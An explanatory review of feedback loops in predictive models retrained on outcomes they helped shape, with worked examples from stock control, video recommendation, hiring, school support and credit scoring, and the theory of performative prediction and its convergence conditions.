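# Feedback and drift in models retrained on flawed outcome data they help to create

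## How a model comes to learn from outcomes it has influenced

Predictive models use records of earlier cases to estimate something not yet known, such as how many loaves a shop will sell tomorrow or whether a job applicant will do well. Organisations usually retrain these models every few weeks or months, fitting them to newer records and replacing the old version. The newer records come from a period when the old version was in use. People acted on its predictions, and their actions changed some of the outcomes and determined which others people saw. A model is in a feedback loop when its output changes the data used to train its next version.

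Such loops are common, because people react to most predictions that concern them. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives election polls, epidemiological forecasts, credit scores, online recommendations, traffic estimates and chatbots as examples, and considers the loop unavoidable in real learning systems. The records also contain ordinary mistakes that would be there without any loop. The combination is worrying because a wrong entry shapes the model, the model shapes what people do next, and the result goes into the record as if it were fresh evidence.

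### Once round the loop

For example, a shop's stock-control model forecasts that a product will run out by Friday. In response, the ordering system brings a delivery forward, so the shelf stays full and the till records steady sales. Some weeks later, the firm retrains the model on those sales and uses the new version to make the next forecast.

The sales figures don't show that a shortage was coming. Xie, Zhang and Cheung (2026) point out in *When Prediction Shapes the Future* that flat sales could mean either that demand was steady or that it was volatile and the early delivery made up for it. If the retrained model treats demand as steady, it will forecast no shortage the next time a similar week occurs, nobody will order early, and the shelf will be empty by Friday.

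Xie and colleagues expect this kind of contamination to grow with every cycle, but their paper is a research agenda and contains no experiment. The shop example shows why the growth is not certain. A firm that logs empty shelves gives its next model a record of the shortages to learn from, but if it logs only sales, a week with nothing on the shelf looks like a week in which nobody wanted the product. Whether contamination grows therefore depends a good deal on the measured outcome, the recorded result that engineers train the model to predict.

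The action that follows a prediction need not be automatic, and someone other than the model's owner may take it. A navigation service, for example, only displays travel times, and drivers choose their own routes. Training language models on text that earlier language models wrote creates a similar loop, but it is a separate subject because it involves no measurement of an outcome.

### How the record can be wrong

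A firm that wants to hire people who will do the job well can't measure job performance directly, so it relies on managers' reviews. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use this as an example of measurement error, the difference between the measured outcome and the true one. Suppose one manager habitually underrates night-shift workers. A model trained on the reviews will then rate applicants who resemble those workers as poor prospects. The usual accuracy check will not catch the problem, because it compares the model's predictions with more of the same reviews.

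Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the recorded result perfectly and ask what concerns would remain. In the hiring case, the concern is that the firm would have a perfect forecast only of its managers' opinions.

Some events are never recorded, and if this happens more often in some places or for some people than others, the result is reporting bias. New York City, for example, learns about damaged street trees largely from residents who call or use an app. A street may have few reports because its trees are healthy or because its residents do not report damage, and a simple count cannot distinguish the two. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied these reports and similar ones from Chicago,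 using duplicates to address this problem. The first report about a tree establishes that the damage exists, and the rate of further reports about the same tree before an inspector comes shows how readily people nearby report problems.

By that measure, people in downtown Manhattan reported problems at about three times the rate of people in Queens, even after the researchers adjusted for the type and seriousness of the problem. Reporting rates rose with income, population density, the share of college graduates and the share of white residents. The pattern does not seem to be limited to trees. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes later work by Agostini, Pierson and Garg, who combined 9.6 million New York reports with a million government inspection ratings, across 139 types of incident, and again found more reporting from richer neighbourhoods. Inspection ratings help because they do not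 depend on anybody complaining, though the city has far fewer of them. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017), named after the city's telephone line for complaints, had already warned that analysts were building predictive models on such requests and that these differences in who complains could make the models worse.

The third flaw comes from the decision itself. An employer learns how well the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that are visible only for cases a decision let through. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) discusses the hiring example and a partial solution: recruiters apply different standards, so a candidate rejected by one may be hired by another. Without such variation, a model that wrongly rates a group of applicants as unsuitable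 can keep making that mistake indefinitely, because nobody from the group is hired and there are no outcomes to correct it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that bail decisions, school admissions and loans have the same structure.

These flaws often occur together. The employer's data cover only the people it hired, and record a manager's opinion of them rather than their actual performance. Collecting more reviews of current staff would add no data on the applicants who never joined.

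### When the record is right and the outcome has changed

A record can also be accurate and still mislead the next model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of some school districts in the United States that use a model to estimate each pupil's chance of graduating and give extra help to those with low scores. Suppose a pupil with a low score gets a tutor and graduates. The entry "graduated" is true, and nobody is missing from the data, but the prediction led to the help that changed the outcome. This effect of a deployed prediction on the people or outcomes it predicts is called performativity, and in this case it is the reason for using the model.

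After retraining on data in which pupils with this background graduate, the model may rate the next such pupil as low-risk, and the school may then offer no tutor. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Coston and colleagues that found models built this way systematically underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would respond best to help. Better record-keeping alone would not fix this, because no one can observe what would have happened to a tutored pupil without the tutor.

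Whether a model can influence the outcomes it learns from depends on the task. A model that estimates the nutritional content of a meal may learn from bad labels, but its estimate does not alter the meal. In hiring, tutoring and stock control, the prediction leads to a decision that affects the result. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a research review by Fybish and Susnjak (2025), adopts a classification of feedback loops by Pagan and colleagues. In one class, past decisions determine which cases enter the training data; in another, they alter the outcomes themselves. A single system can contain both, so a surprising pattern in its data may have either cause.

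### Predictions that come true and predictions that defeat themselves

Performativity can move an outcome towards the prediction or away from it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates the first case with online video. A platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling. Traffic forecasts tend to be self-defeating (many papers use the term self-negating). If a service announces that a route is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up.

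The difference often lies in how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, since each wants to withdraw money if the rest are about to. Drivers choosing a road are hermits. A forecast of a crowd therefore attracts trackers and deters hermits. The distinction does not cover the school example, in which an institution reacts to the forecast of failure in order to make it untrue.

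When forecasts are scored against what later happened, a self-fulfilling forecast looks accurate even if it began as a mistake, and a self-defeating one looks like an error even though it may have been the most useful forecast the model made. Xie and colleagues observe that low error can mean that a model has captured how demand behaves, or that the system has steered demand towards the forecast.

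### The question before machine learning

Social scientists discussed how predictions can change outcomes long before models were retrained on the results. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern held that a forecast published with authority would itself cause economic activity and so change the result it described. He concluded, in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's account, that economic theory and statistics alone could not make economic forecasting possible. The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an invented but typical bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, which makes it insolvent. Predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. Merton also explained that such errors last because the prophet "will cite the actual course of events as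 proof" of having been right. He mentioned self-defeating predictions only in a footnote, where he used the term "suicidal prophecy".

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, in a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon, in one on election polls, challenged this pessimism. They argued that a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction and publish a figure that would still turn out right. Suppose, for example, that voters sympathise with the underdog, so that a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote after a poll that gave her no support, but only 40 per cent after a poll that gave her 100. If her vote changes without sudden jumps as the published figure rises from 0 to 100, the poll and the result must agree at some figure. If her vote falls in a straight line, that figure is 50 per cent.

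This proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that forecasters can find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that they must know exactly how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, and may never be able to know this. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), some critics doubted that real reactions are free of jumps. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that in a more general model of an economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986) still maintained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* that in most cases of self-defeating prediction, at least one correct prediction exists in principle.

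In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster who can observe how outcomes respond to predictions can always find predictions that match the outcomes on average, using a practical amount of data and computation, even if people's reactions change abruptly as the forecast changes. But such predictions can be worthless. Suppose people always bring about an event when the forecast calls it certain, and leave it to a coin toss when the forecast is 50 per cent. A constant forecast of 50 per cent would be right on average but would give no useful information, while a forecast of certainty would come true every time. A match between forecasts and recorded outcomes is therefore weak evidence that a model works well.

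Little of the older debate reached statistics or computer science. Classical machine learning assumes that no model can affect the source of the data. This is reasonable for a program that reads handwritten digits, since misreading a 7 does not change what was written. Researchers did not drop the assumption systematically until 2020, with the formal theory of performative prediction.

### Drift from the model and drift from the world

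Engineers usually notice this problem as drift, a change over time in the data or in how the data relate to the outcome, and they retrain the model. Fybish and Susnjak separate drift that comes from outside from drift that the model's own deployment causes. If an office block opens next to a sandwich shop, lunchtime sales rise for reasons unrelated to any forecast. But if a forecasting model leads the shop to stock too few sandwiches and regular customers go elsewhere, sales fall because of the model.

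For the office block, retraining is the right response, because the new figures describe the new neighbourhood. It is less clearly a solution to the lost customers. The new version will match the lower sales, the shop will order less again, and more customers may leave. More generally, Kehrenberg and colleagues say that each newly deployed model can shift the data again, so the firm soon has to retrain and until then uses a model that no longer fits.

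Sales figures alone may not be enough to tell which kind of drift is happening, particularly if the office block opens in the same month that the regulars leave. Hardt shows that in a simple setting, where only the model changes the data and always does so in the same way, comparing three successive versions is enough to work out how strongly outcomes respond to predictions. If the outside world is also changing, this comparison can't isolate the model's share of the change without further assumptions about how the world is changing.

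## Video recommendation and the arithmetic of a feedback loop

When a video platform most prominently features the videos with the highest predicted watch time, its predictions become partly self-fulfilling. Hardt uses this case to derive how repeated retraining changes a prediction. With one addition, the same algebra shows when an error in the recorded data will grow from one model version to the next.

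### From one model to the next

Hardt divides the average watch time of a video into two parts. One is the stable signal, s, which does not depend on the model and might reflect the quality of the video. The other is proportional to the current prediction. The feedback strength, φ (Hardt's symbol is β), is the number of extra minutes people watch when the prediction rises by one minute:

average watch time = s + φ × current prediction

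Suppose s is 10 minutes, φ is 0.5, and the first model predicts 0 for the video. The platform does not promote it, and people watch for 10 minutes on average. The retrained model predicts 10, the platform promotes the video a little, and average watch time rises to 10 + 5 = 15. Later models predict 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and the predictions approach 20. A prediction of 20 produces a watch time of 10 + 10 = 20, so retraining on the result changes nothing. Such a model is at a stable point, meaning it best fits the data that its own use produces.

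The general rule follows from what training does. Hardt assumes that engineers choose the prediction with the smallest average squared distance from the recorded watch times, plus a penalty, δ, on the square of the prediction. If m is a video's average watch time and a is a candidate prediction, training has to minimise

(a − m)² + δa²

The slope of this expression is 2(a − m) + 2δa, which is zero when a = m / (1 + δ). Replacing m with s + φ × current prediction gives the update:

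next prediction = (s + φ × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

At the limit, the next prediction equals the current one, so the limit is s / (1 + δ − φ). Each retraining multiplies the distance from this limit by φ / (1 + δ). The predictions therefore converge from every starting point if and only if φ lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. In the example, with no penalty, the distance halves each time, from 20 to 10 to 5.

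Promotion also changes which videos and viewers appear in the data, and how often. Hardt proves that this does not affect the rule as long as no kind of video disappears from the data. A large platform may not meet this condition, because a video with a low prediction may get no viewers and so produce no data to correct the prediction.

### A clock that runs one minute too long

Hardt's model contains no measurement error, so the calculation here is an extension of the model, not one of Hardt's results. Suppose the video player's clock keeps running for a minute after each visitor stops watching. The recorded watch time then exceeds the true watch time by a constant error, e, of one minute. The extra minute is indistinguishable from real watch time in the training data, so e is added to s in the formula, and the prediction settles at (s + e) / (1 + δ − φ).

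With s = 10, φ = 0.5 and no penalty, the prediction settles at 22, against 20 without the error. True watch time at that point is 10 + 0.5 × 22 = 21. One of the two extra minutes is clock error. People really do watch for the other minute, because the platform overrates the video and promotes it more. An engineer who compared the prediction with the log would find 22 in both.

| Feedback strength φ | Settled prediction, no error | Settled prediction, e = 1 | True watch time, e = 1 |
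|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 6.67 | 7.33 | 6.33 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 22 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 110 | 109 |

At φ = 0.9, the same faulty clock adds ten minutes to the prediction, and nine of them are real viewing. φ could be negative if heavy promotion put the video in front of people who soon gave up on it. At φ = −0.5, for example, the overestimate lowers true watch time by a third of a minute. This offsets part of the clock's error, so the prediction rises by only two-thirds of a minute.

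A steady error therefore grows when feedback is positive, but only up to e / (1 − φ), provided φ is below 1 and there is no penalty. A single mistake fades instead. If a software fault pushed the prediction from 20 to 28 for one round at φ = 0.5, with the clock working properly, later models would predict 24, 22 and 21. Stronger feedback makes steady errors larger and also slows the recovery from temporary ones. At φ = 0.9, it would take about seven retrainings to halve the same mistake.

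For the same reason, the error would shrink only gradually after the clock was repaired. At φ = 0.5, the first correct log would show 21 minutes, because the recommender would still be promoting the video based on the old prediction of 22. The next log would show 20.5, and the surplus over 20 would keep halving with each new model.

### Why a penalty tames strong feedback

At φ = 1 there is no stable point, since every retraining adds another ten minutes to the prediction. At φ = 1.5 the predictions are 0, 10, 25 and 47.5 minutes, and they keep growing without limit. No actual video could follow that path for long, because viewers run out of time, but the sequence shows what the retraining rule would do on its own.

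With a penalty of δ = 1, each new prediction is half what it would otherwise be. The distance from the limit shrinks by a quarter each round, and the prediction settles at 10 / (2 − 1.5) = 20. Engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting the noise in a small sample. Here the penalty keeps the model's influence on its own data from building up, and Hardt shows that a large enough δ can control positive feedback of any strength. Earlier theory guaranteed convergence mainly where the model's influence was small.

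The penalty reduces accuracy. With a prediction of 20 and φ = 1.5, people actually watch for 10 + 1.5 × 20 = 40 minutes, twice the prediction. Hardt converts the penalised limit back to the stable point of the original problem by multiplying it by (1 + δ − φ) / (1 − φ). This works well for φ below 1, but for φ = 1.5 it gives −20 minutes, which solves the equation but is useless as a watch time.

A platform that only needs to rank videos can use predictions that are all too low. If φ is the same for every video, each settled prediction is the same multiple of that video's s, so the ranking is correct despite the errors in predicted minutes. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking by stable signal but not the absolute numbers. In Hardt's illustration, clicks depend 90 per cent on where the model displays an item and 10 per cent on its quality, and repeated retraining still eventually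 settles on quality.

The predictions may take a long time to align with quality. Hardt proves that they eventually do in a version where engineers rescale the whole set of predictions to a fixed size after each retraining. With the 90 and 10 per cent split, the theorem guarantees that a measure of the remaining misalignment falls by at least a tenth per round. At that minimum rate, cutting the measure to a tenth of its starting value takes about 22 retrainings, or nearly two years for a firm that retrains monthly.

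The result about ranking also depends on φ being equal across videos. Hardt's formulas allow it to vary, in which case a weaker video can rank above a stronger one. For example, video A has s = 10 and φ = 0.5, and video B has s = 8 but φ = 0.75, perhaps because its thumbnail works especially well at the top of the page. Without a penalty, A settles at 20 and B at 32, so B ranks higher. A penalty of δ = 1 brings them to 6.67 and 6.4, which restores the right order.

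Errors that differ between videos are harder to deal with. A clock that adds a minute to every video doesn't change their order, but one that adds three minutes only to videos with long closing credits can move a 9-minute video above a 10-minute one. Neither a penalty nor rescaling will help, because retraining converges on s + e, which puts the videos in the wrong order.

### Recovering φ from three successive models

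As long as s and φ stay constant, a firm can calculate the feedback strength φ from three successive models' predictions for one video. It divides the second change in the prediction by the first. The stable part is the same in both updates and cancels, so the ratio is φ / (1 + δ), and multiplying by 1 + δ gives φ. Hardt's full formula does the same for all videos together.

With the faulty clock, φ = 0.5 and no penalty, the first three models predict 0, 11 and 16.5. The predictions rise by 11 and then by 5.5, and dividing the second rise by the first gives the correct φ, 0.5. The stable part is the second prediction minus φ times the first, 11 − 0.5 × 0 = 11. The firm can then calculate the limit, 11 / (1 − 0.5) = 22, without waiting for more retraining.

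But the true stable signal is 10. The method has included the clock's extra minute in the stable part, because the three predictions can't distinguish this case from a video with s = 11 and a perfect clock. More versions would not help, since the history of retraining can reveal how strong the feedback is but can't separate a steady error from a steady signal. Separating them requires an independent measurement, such as checking a random sample of log entries against what viewers really did.

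Hardt's proof also assumes unlimited data. With finite data, each model has a small random error, and near the limit successive predictions differ so little that this error could easily obscure the ratio. The early rounds, or the first few after a deliberate change to the model, should therefore be the most informative.

A bigger difficulty is that s and φ may change between rounds. Suppose φ is 0.5 throughout and the clock is accurate, but a news event raises s from 10 to 12 after the first retraining. The models predict 0, 10 and 17, and the ratio of the two increases gives an estimate of 0.7 for φ. The firm would forecast a limit of 33 minutes when the true limit is 24.

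A change in φ can mislead even more. If the models predict 10 and then 15, and a redesign of the page raises φ from 0.5 to 0.8, the next prediction is 10 + 0.8 × 15 = 22. The predictions rise by 5 and then 7, so the apparent φ is 7/5 = 1.4. The firm would think it had a runaway loop, although the predictions were approaching a limit of 50.

Hardt proves that, even under these conditions, the starting model eventually stops affecting the predictions if the size of φ always stays below some fixed level that is less than 1 + δ. Two platforms that began with different models and then met the same conditions would end up making the same predictions. Those predictions may never settle, though. If viewers' habits follow the seasons, for instance, the predictions end up following a yearly cycle.

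### How strongly placement steers people

The arithmetic does not determine how large φ is in practice. φ is the product of how far a higher prediction moves an item up the page and how much the higher position changes what people do. The platform controls the first factor, and outsiders can measure the second if they can shuffle the items on the page.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged web search results before the user saw them. It randomly showed either the original page or one of several alternatives. Some alternatives swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. This took around 40 milliseconds, and anyone who repeated a search got the same arrangement, so users had little reason to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension collected 56,971 clicks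 from 85 people, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning.

On Google, the first result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When it was swapped with the second, its share fell to 24 per cent. When it was moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. On pages with a shopping box, moving it down one place, combined with the advertisements and boxes above the results, reduced its clicks by 66 per cent.

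In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that this puts all of these rankings close to a stable point. If a search engine learned only from clicks, its data would appear to confirm almost any of these orders. The data still contained a trace of stable signal, since Google's usual first result drew more clicks in the top place than either of its rivals did when the extension moved them there.

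The participants were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general public. The study also included only about 600 Bing searches. The European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for a two-place shift in Britain, which makes the Google result more credible. Placement seems to matter less in search advertising. According to *Performative Power* (2022), earlier research by Narayanan and Kalyanam implies that an advertisement gets about 21 per cent more clicks in the first slot than in the second.

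People browsing for a film may not have something particular in mind, as search users usually do. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) fitted a statistical model of choice to viewing data from two million Netflix users. They estimated that recommending a title to an average user triples that person's chance of watching it.

They also compared a user to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average user who does not get the recommendation, to explain why the first is more likely to watch it. Existing taste accounts for 51.3 per cent of the gap, because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already inclined to watch them. The effect that a recommendation has on anybody accounts for 6.8 per cent. The remaining 41.9 per cent arises because recommendations work better on the people Netflix picks for them. Recommendations therefore cause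 the last two parts, nearly half of the gap, but a viewing log alone is not enough to separate their effect from that of existing taste.

These figures come from a model, not directly from an experiment, and most of the researchers worked at Netflix. They tested the model against a separate experiment that randomly varied which kinds of title users saw. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the results. None of this work gives a value for φ, because it does not measure how far an extra minute of predicted viewing would move a title up the page. An extra minute might move one clip from second place to first and leave another in fortieth, so a single constant φ is at best an average.

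### A short campaign with lasting effects

Experiments on placement capture one turn of the loop. To see the whole loop, researchers need to change what people see, let the model retrain on their reactions, and watch what it then recommends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) come close in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, with an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms.

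The platform had asked 28 celebrities to record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, it added a small bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen tenth of its users. The bonus applied only between 1 and 5 in the morning and stopped once a user had received one reminder. The change was tiny, since a typical user gets about 400 videos a day. Only 18 per cent of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the control group.

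In a sample of 200,000 users, the campaign raised late-night use by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent. The effect outlasted the bonus, with late-night use still 3.6 per cent above the control group in the eighth week after the campaign and total use about 1 per cent higher for six weeks. Treated users who never opened the app at night showed no change, which is good evidence that the reminders caused the effect, rather than some other difference between the groups.

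Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to retraining. They argue that the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and so rarely showed them celebrity clips, which left it with little data to correct the mistake. The reminders caused it to show more of these clips, people watched them, and models retrained on the new data changed the feed. Consistent with this explanation, the mix of recommended videos shifted for weeks towards categories that had been popular with fans of celebrity content before the experiment.

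The randomisation shows that the campaign caused the lasting increase, but not that it did so through retraining. Luo and colleagues argue that persuasion or novelty would have worn off sooner and would not have changed the mix so systematically. A new habit of watching at night is harder to rule out. The platform uses the time of day to score videos, so people who stay up later might get a different mix even from an unchanged model. Celebrity entertainment's own share of recommendations rose only 0.6 per cent over the eight weeks after the campaign, while the share for games rose 3.9 per cent. A cleaner test would randomise whether the next model trains on reactions to the boosted videos, and compare the resulting feeds.

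### Do recommenders narrow taste?

Much of the early concern about these loops was that they would make people's viewing narrower or more alike. This concern rested largely on simulations, because few researchers had access to a working platform. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users who chose items partly by their own preferences and partly by position in a list. They compared recommenders that trained once with ones that retrained at every step on behaviour they had already influenced. Retraining made users' choices more alike than an ideal recommender would have, without users benefiting more from what they chose.

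*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) distinguishes echo chambers from filter bubbles, which people often confuse. In an echo chamber, repeated exposure strengthens or weakens a person's interest in something. A filter bubble is the limited selection that the system serves. The paper derives conditions under which interests drift to extremes and illustrates them with synthetic data. The simulation assumes that users like an item more each time they interact with it, so some of the drift comes from that assumption, and the recommender mainly changes how fast the drift happens.

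In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the study by Chaney and colleagues and showed how fragile such findings could be. The original study measured how alike users had become by pairing each user with the one the algorithm currently considered most similar. Winecoff and colleagues at first paired users by their true preferences instead, a difference of one line of code. With that change, two of the standard algorithms made behaviour less uniform than the ideal recommender did, the opposite of what the original measure had shown. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because they averaged 400 runs. *T-RECS* (2021), which describes a simulation tool and a replication of the same study, also uses 400 runs per model, where the original used ten. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, but they measure different things.

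More recent simulations start from real records. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) used Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening histories, retrained several recommenders at regular intervals, and varied how often simulated users followed the suggestions. By the end of a run, users who followed suggestions more often had sometimes consumed a wider range of items. But at any fixed rate of following suggestions, each user's range shrank over time under every recommender. The rate mainly affected how varied users' choices were at the start, not how they changed later. Part of the narrowing may therefore come from the simulated users themselves, who make most of their own choices from popular items and things they have bought before.

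The largest recent field experiment, however, found that improving recommendations reduced concentration, at least over a short period. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-day experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept the old recommender, and the other received every improvement that Netflix released. In the second group, a standard index of concentration fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and by 1.2 per cent for viewing. Plays moved from the most popular 5 per cent of titles to moderately popular ones, while the least popular half hardly gained. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2 per cent.

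This is much better evidence about real viewers than any simulation, but it concerns a somewhat different question. The two groups differed in a package of engineering changes, including new model designs and new weights for plays and ratings, not in whether the model learned from its own effects. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix at the time, suggest that better models need less data to identify who would like a less popular title, so they default to hits less often. If they are right, better models can offset a tendency for popular titles to gain from their own popularity, at least for titles with enough viewers to learn from.

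Some of the disagreement is about whether researchers measure variety for each person or across the whole audience. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment on Spotify by Holtz and colleagues (2020) as evidence that recommendations reduce the variety of what people listen to. Aridor and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that personalisation spreads consumption across more products. Both can be true if each listener settles into a different niche, because individuals then hear a narrower range while the audience's total listening is spread more widely.

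## Loan applicants who react, and loans whose outcome is never seen

Loan applicants have a reason to look good to the model that scores them, so a credit model can change its own data before anyone borrows. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) used this case as an example. The paper founded the field of the same name, the mathematical study of learning when the deployed model changes the data distribution. (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later gave their review the same title.) The 2020 paper simulates a lender to illustrate a theorem about when repeated retraining converges. The theorem assumes that the lender eventually learns every applicant's outcome, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

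### A simulated lender

The simulation starts from real records of 18,357 people, from a credit-scoring competition on the website Kaggle. About 45 per cent of them had defaulted on a loan. Each record has ten features, including age, but applicants in the simulation can alter only three: how much of their available credit they use, how many credit lines they have open and how many real estate loans they hold. The lender uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of default.

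Applicants want a low score, but changing a feature takes effort. If a feature has weight θ and an applicant moves it from x to x′, the applicant chooses x′ to maximise

−θx′ − (x′ − x)² / 2ε

The first term is the benefit of a lower score, and the second is the penalty for the change. The slope of this expression is zero at x′ = x − εθ, so a larger ε means a stronger reaction. Perdomo and colleagues scaled the features so that one unit is one standard deviation. With ε = 1 and a weight of 0.5, every applicant lowers the feature by half a standard deviation.

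The change has no effect on repayment, so someone who closes a credit line to improve their score is as likely to default as before. Applicants all change their features by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, but they all look safer than the people in the lender's old data. The lender retrains on the altered features, applicants react to the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Perdomo and colleagues set the strength of applicants' reactions, ε, to 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000. When ε was small, the model stopped changing after a few retrainings, and when it was large, the model never settled. In a smaller version with only two features, a strong reaction made the weights swing back and forth. The larger values of ε serve more to test the mathematics than to describe borrowers, because at ε = 100 a weight of only 0.1 on a feature would shift everyone's value for that feature by ten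 standard deviations.

### Stable and optimal models

Some definitions make it possible to say what retraining should achieve. Let θ now stand for all of a model's weights together. The distribution map, D, gives the data that result from using each model, so D(θ) is the population of applicants and outcomes that the lender meets after deploying θ. Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

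PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model θ* that has the lowest average loss on D(θ*), with the data held fixed. A search for the optimum compares each candidate on the data it would produce, whereas retraining compares all the candidates on data that the current model produced.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ, and the same algebra applies to a bank that charges riskier customers more. Suppose half the applicants are type A and half are type B. If the bank forecasts a 50 per cent chance of default for everybody, 70 per cent of type A and 30 per cent of type B default. Its model can raise the forecast for A by θ percentage points and lower the forecast for B by the same amount. Interest rates follow the forecasts, so each point of θ raises A's default rate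 by 0.2 points and lowers B's by 0.2 points.

Retraining from θ = 0 moves θ to 20, then 24, then 24.8, approaching 25. At that stable point the bank forecasts a 75 per cent default rate for type A, and 75 per cent default. The average squared error is 0.1875. At the performative optimum, θ = 33.3, the bank would forecast 83 per cent for type A and only 77 per cent would default, but the average squared error would fall to 0.1833. Exaggerating the difference between the types reduces the error because it pushes the actual default rates further from 50 per cent, which makes outcomes easier to predict. The bank could not stay at this optimum by retraining, because the next model would fit the new data and move θ back towards 25.

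At the stable point, five in every hundred type A borrowers default because of what the bank charges them, yet the records make the forecast look perfectly accurate. Type B borrowers benefit, with a default rate of 25 per cent instead of 30. The optimum widens this difference between the two types further. The bank may not want either result, because squared error measures mistakes in the forecasts, not the money the bank loses on defaults. To reduce defaults among type A borrowers, the bank would have to build that aim into the loss function or its pricing.

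Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might deal with the interest-rate effect by predicting default separately for each possible rate. They consider strategic changes by applicants harder to fix, because these changes break the relationships between features and repayment that the model learned from older data.

### When retraining settles

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining converges to a single stable point, whatever model the lender starts with:

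εβ / γ < 1

The sensitivity, ε, limits how much the data change when the model changes. If two models' weights are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. This difference is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the records in one data set must move to turn it into the other. In the credit simulation, ε is the strength of applicants' reactions.

The smoothness, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the weights change. It is unrelated to the β that Hardt uses for feedback strength. The curvature, γ, is the lowest rate at which the slope of the loss increases as the weights move. High curvature gives the loss a sharp minimum, so only a large change in the data can move the best model far.

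In the proof, two lenders deploy models a distance d apart, and then both retrain. Their new data differ by at most εd, which can change the slope of the loss at any given weights by at most βεd. The best model is where the slope is zero, and because the slope rises at a rate of at least γ, the two new models are at most βεd / γ apart. If εβ / γ is 0.5, each retraining at least halves the gap, and ten retrainings reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. If one lender's model is already at the stable point, retraining moves the other lender's model towards it.

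For the linear watch-time model, the same argument gives a ratio of φ / (1 + δ) for positive feedback, because the penalty δ adds curvature. The theorem extends this result to models with many weights and to nonlinear reactions.

In the credit simulation, a penalty on large weights guaranteed a curvature of 1,000 / 18,357, or about 0.054. The smoothness was at least 2, so the condition required ε to be below about 0.027. Only the weakest reaction, 0.01, met it. But retraining can still settle when the condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues also tested a method that takes only one small step towards the best model after each deployment. None of the four reaction strengths met the condition for that method, yet it still settled when ε was small.

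They also prove that none of the assumptions can simply be dropped. In one of their examples, put in terms of loans, a bank offers debt counselling to all its borrowers whenever it forecasts that at least half will default. Suppose the counselling prevents every default, and everybody defaults without it. After a forecast of 100 per cent, nobody defaults, so the retrained model forecasts zero, the bank offers no counselling, and everybody defaults. The forecasts alternate between 0 and 100 per cent for ever, and there is no stable point. The performative optimum is a forecast of 50 per cent, which is always wrong by 50 percentage points, but every other forecast is wrong by more.

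In that case a tiny change in the forecast causes a huge change in the data. Retraining can also fail when people barely react, if the loss function is a straight line. The best model is then always at one end of the permitted range, and a slight change in the data can move it to the other end.

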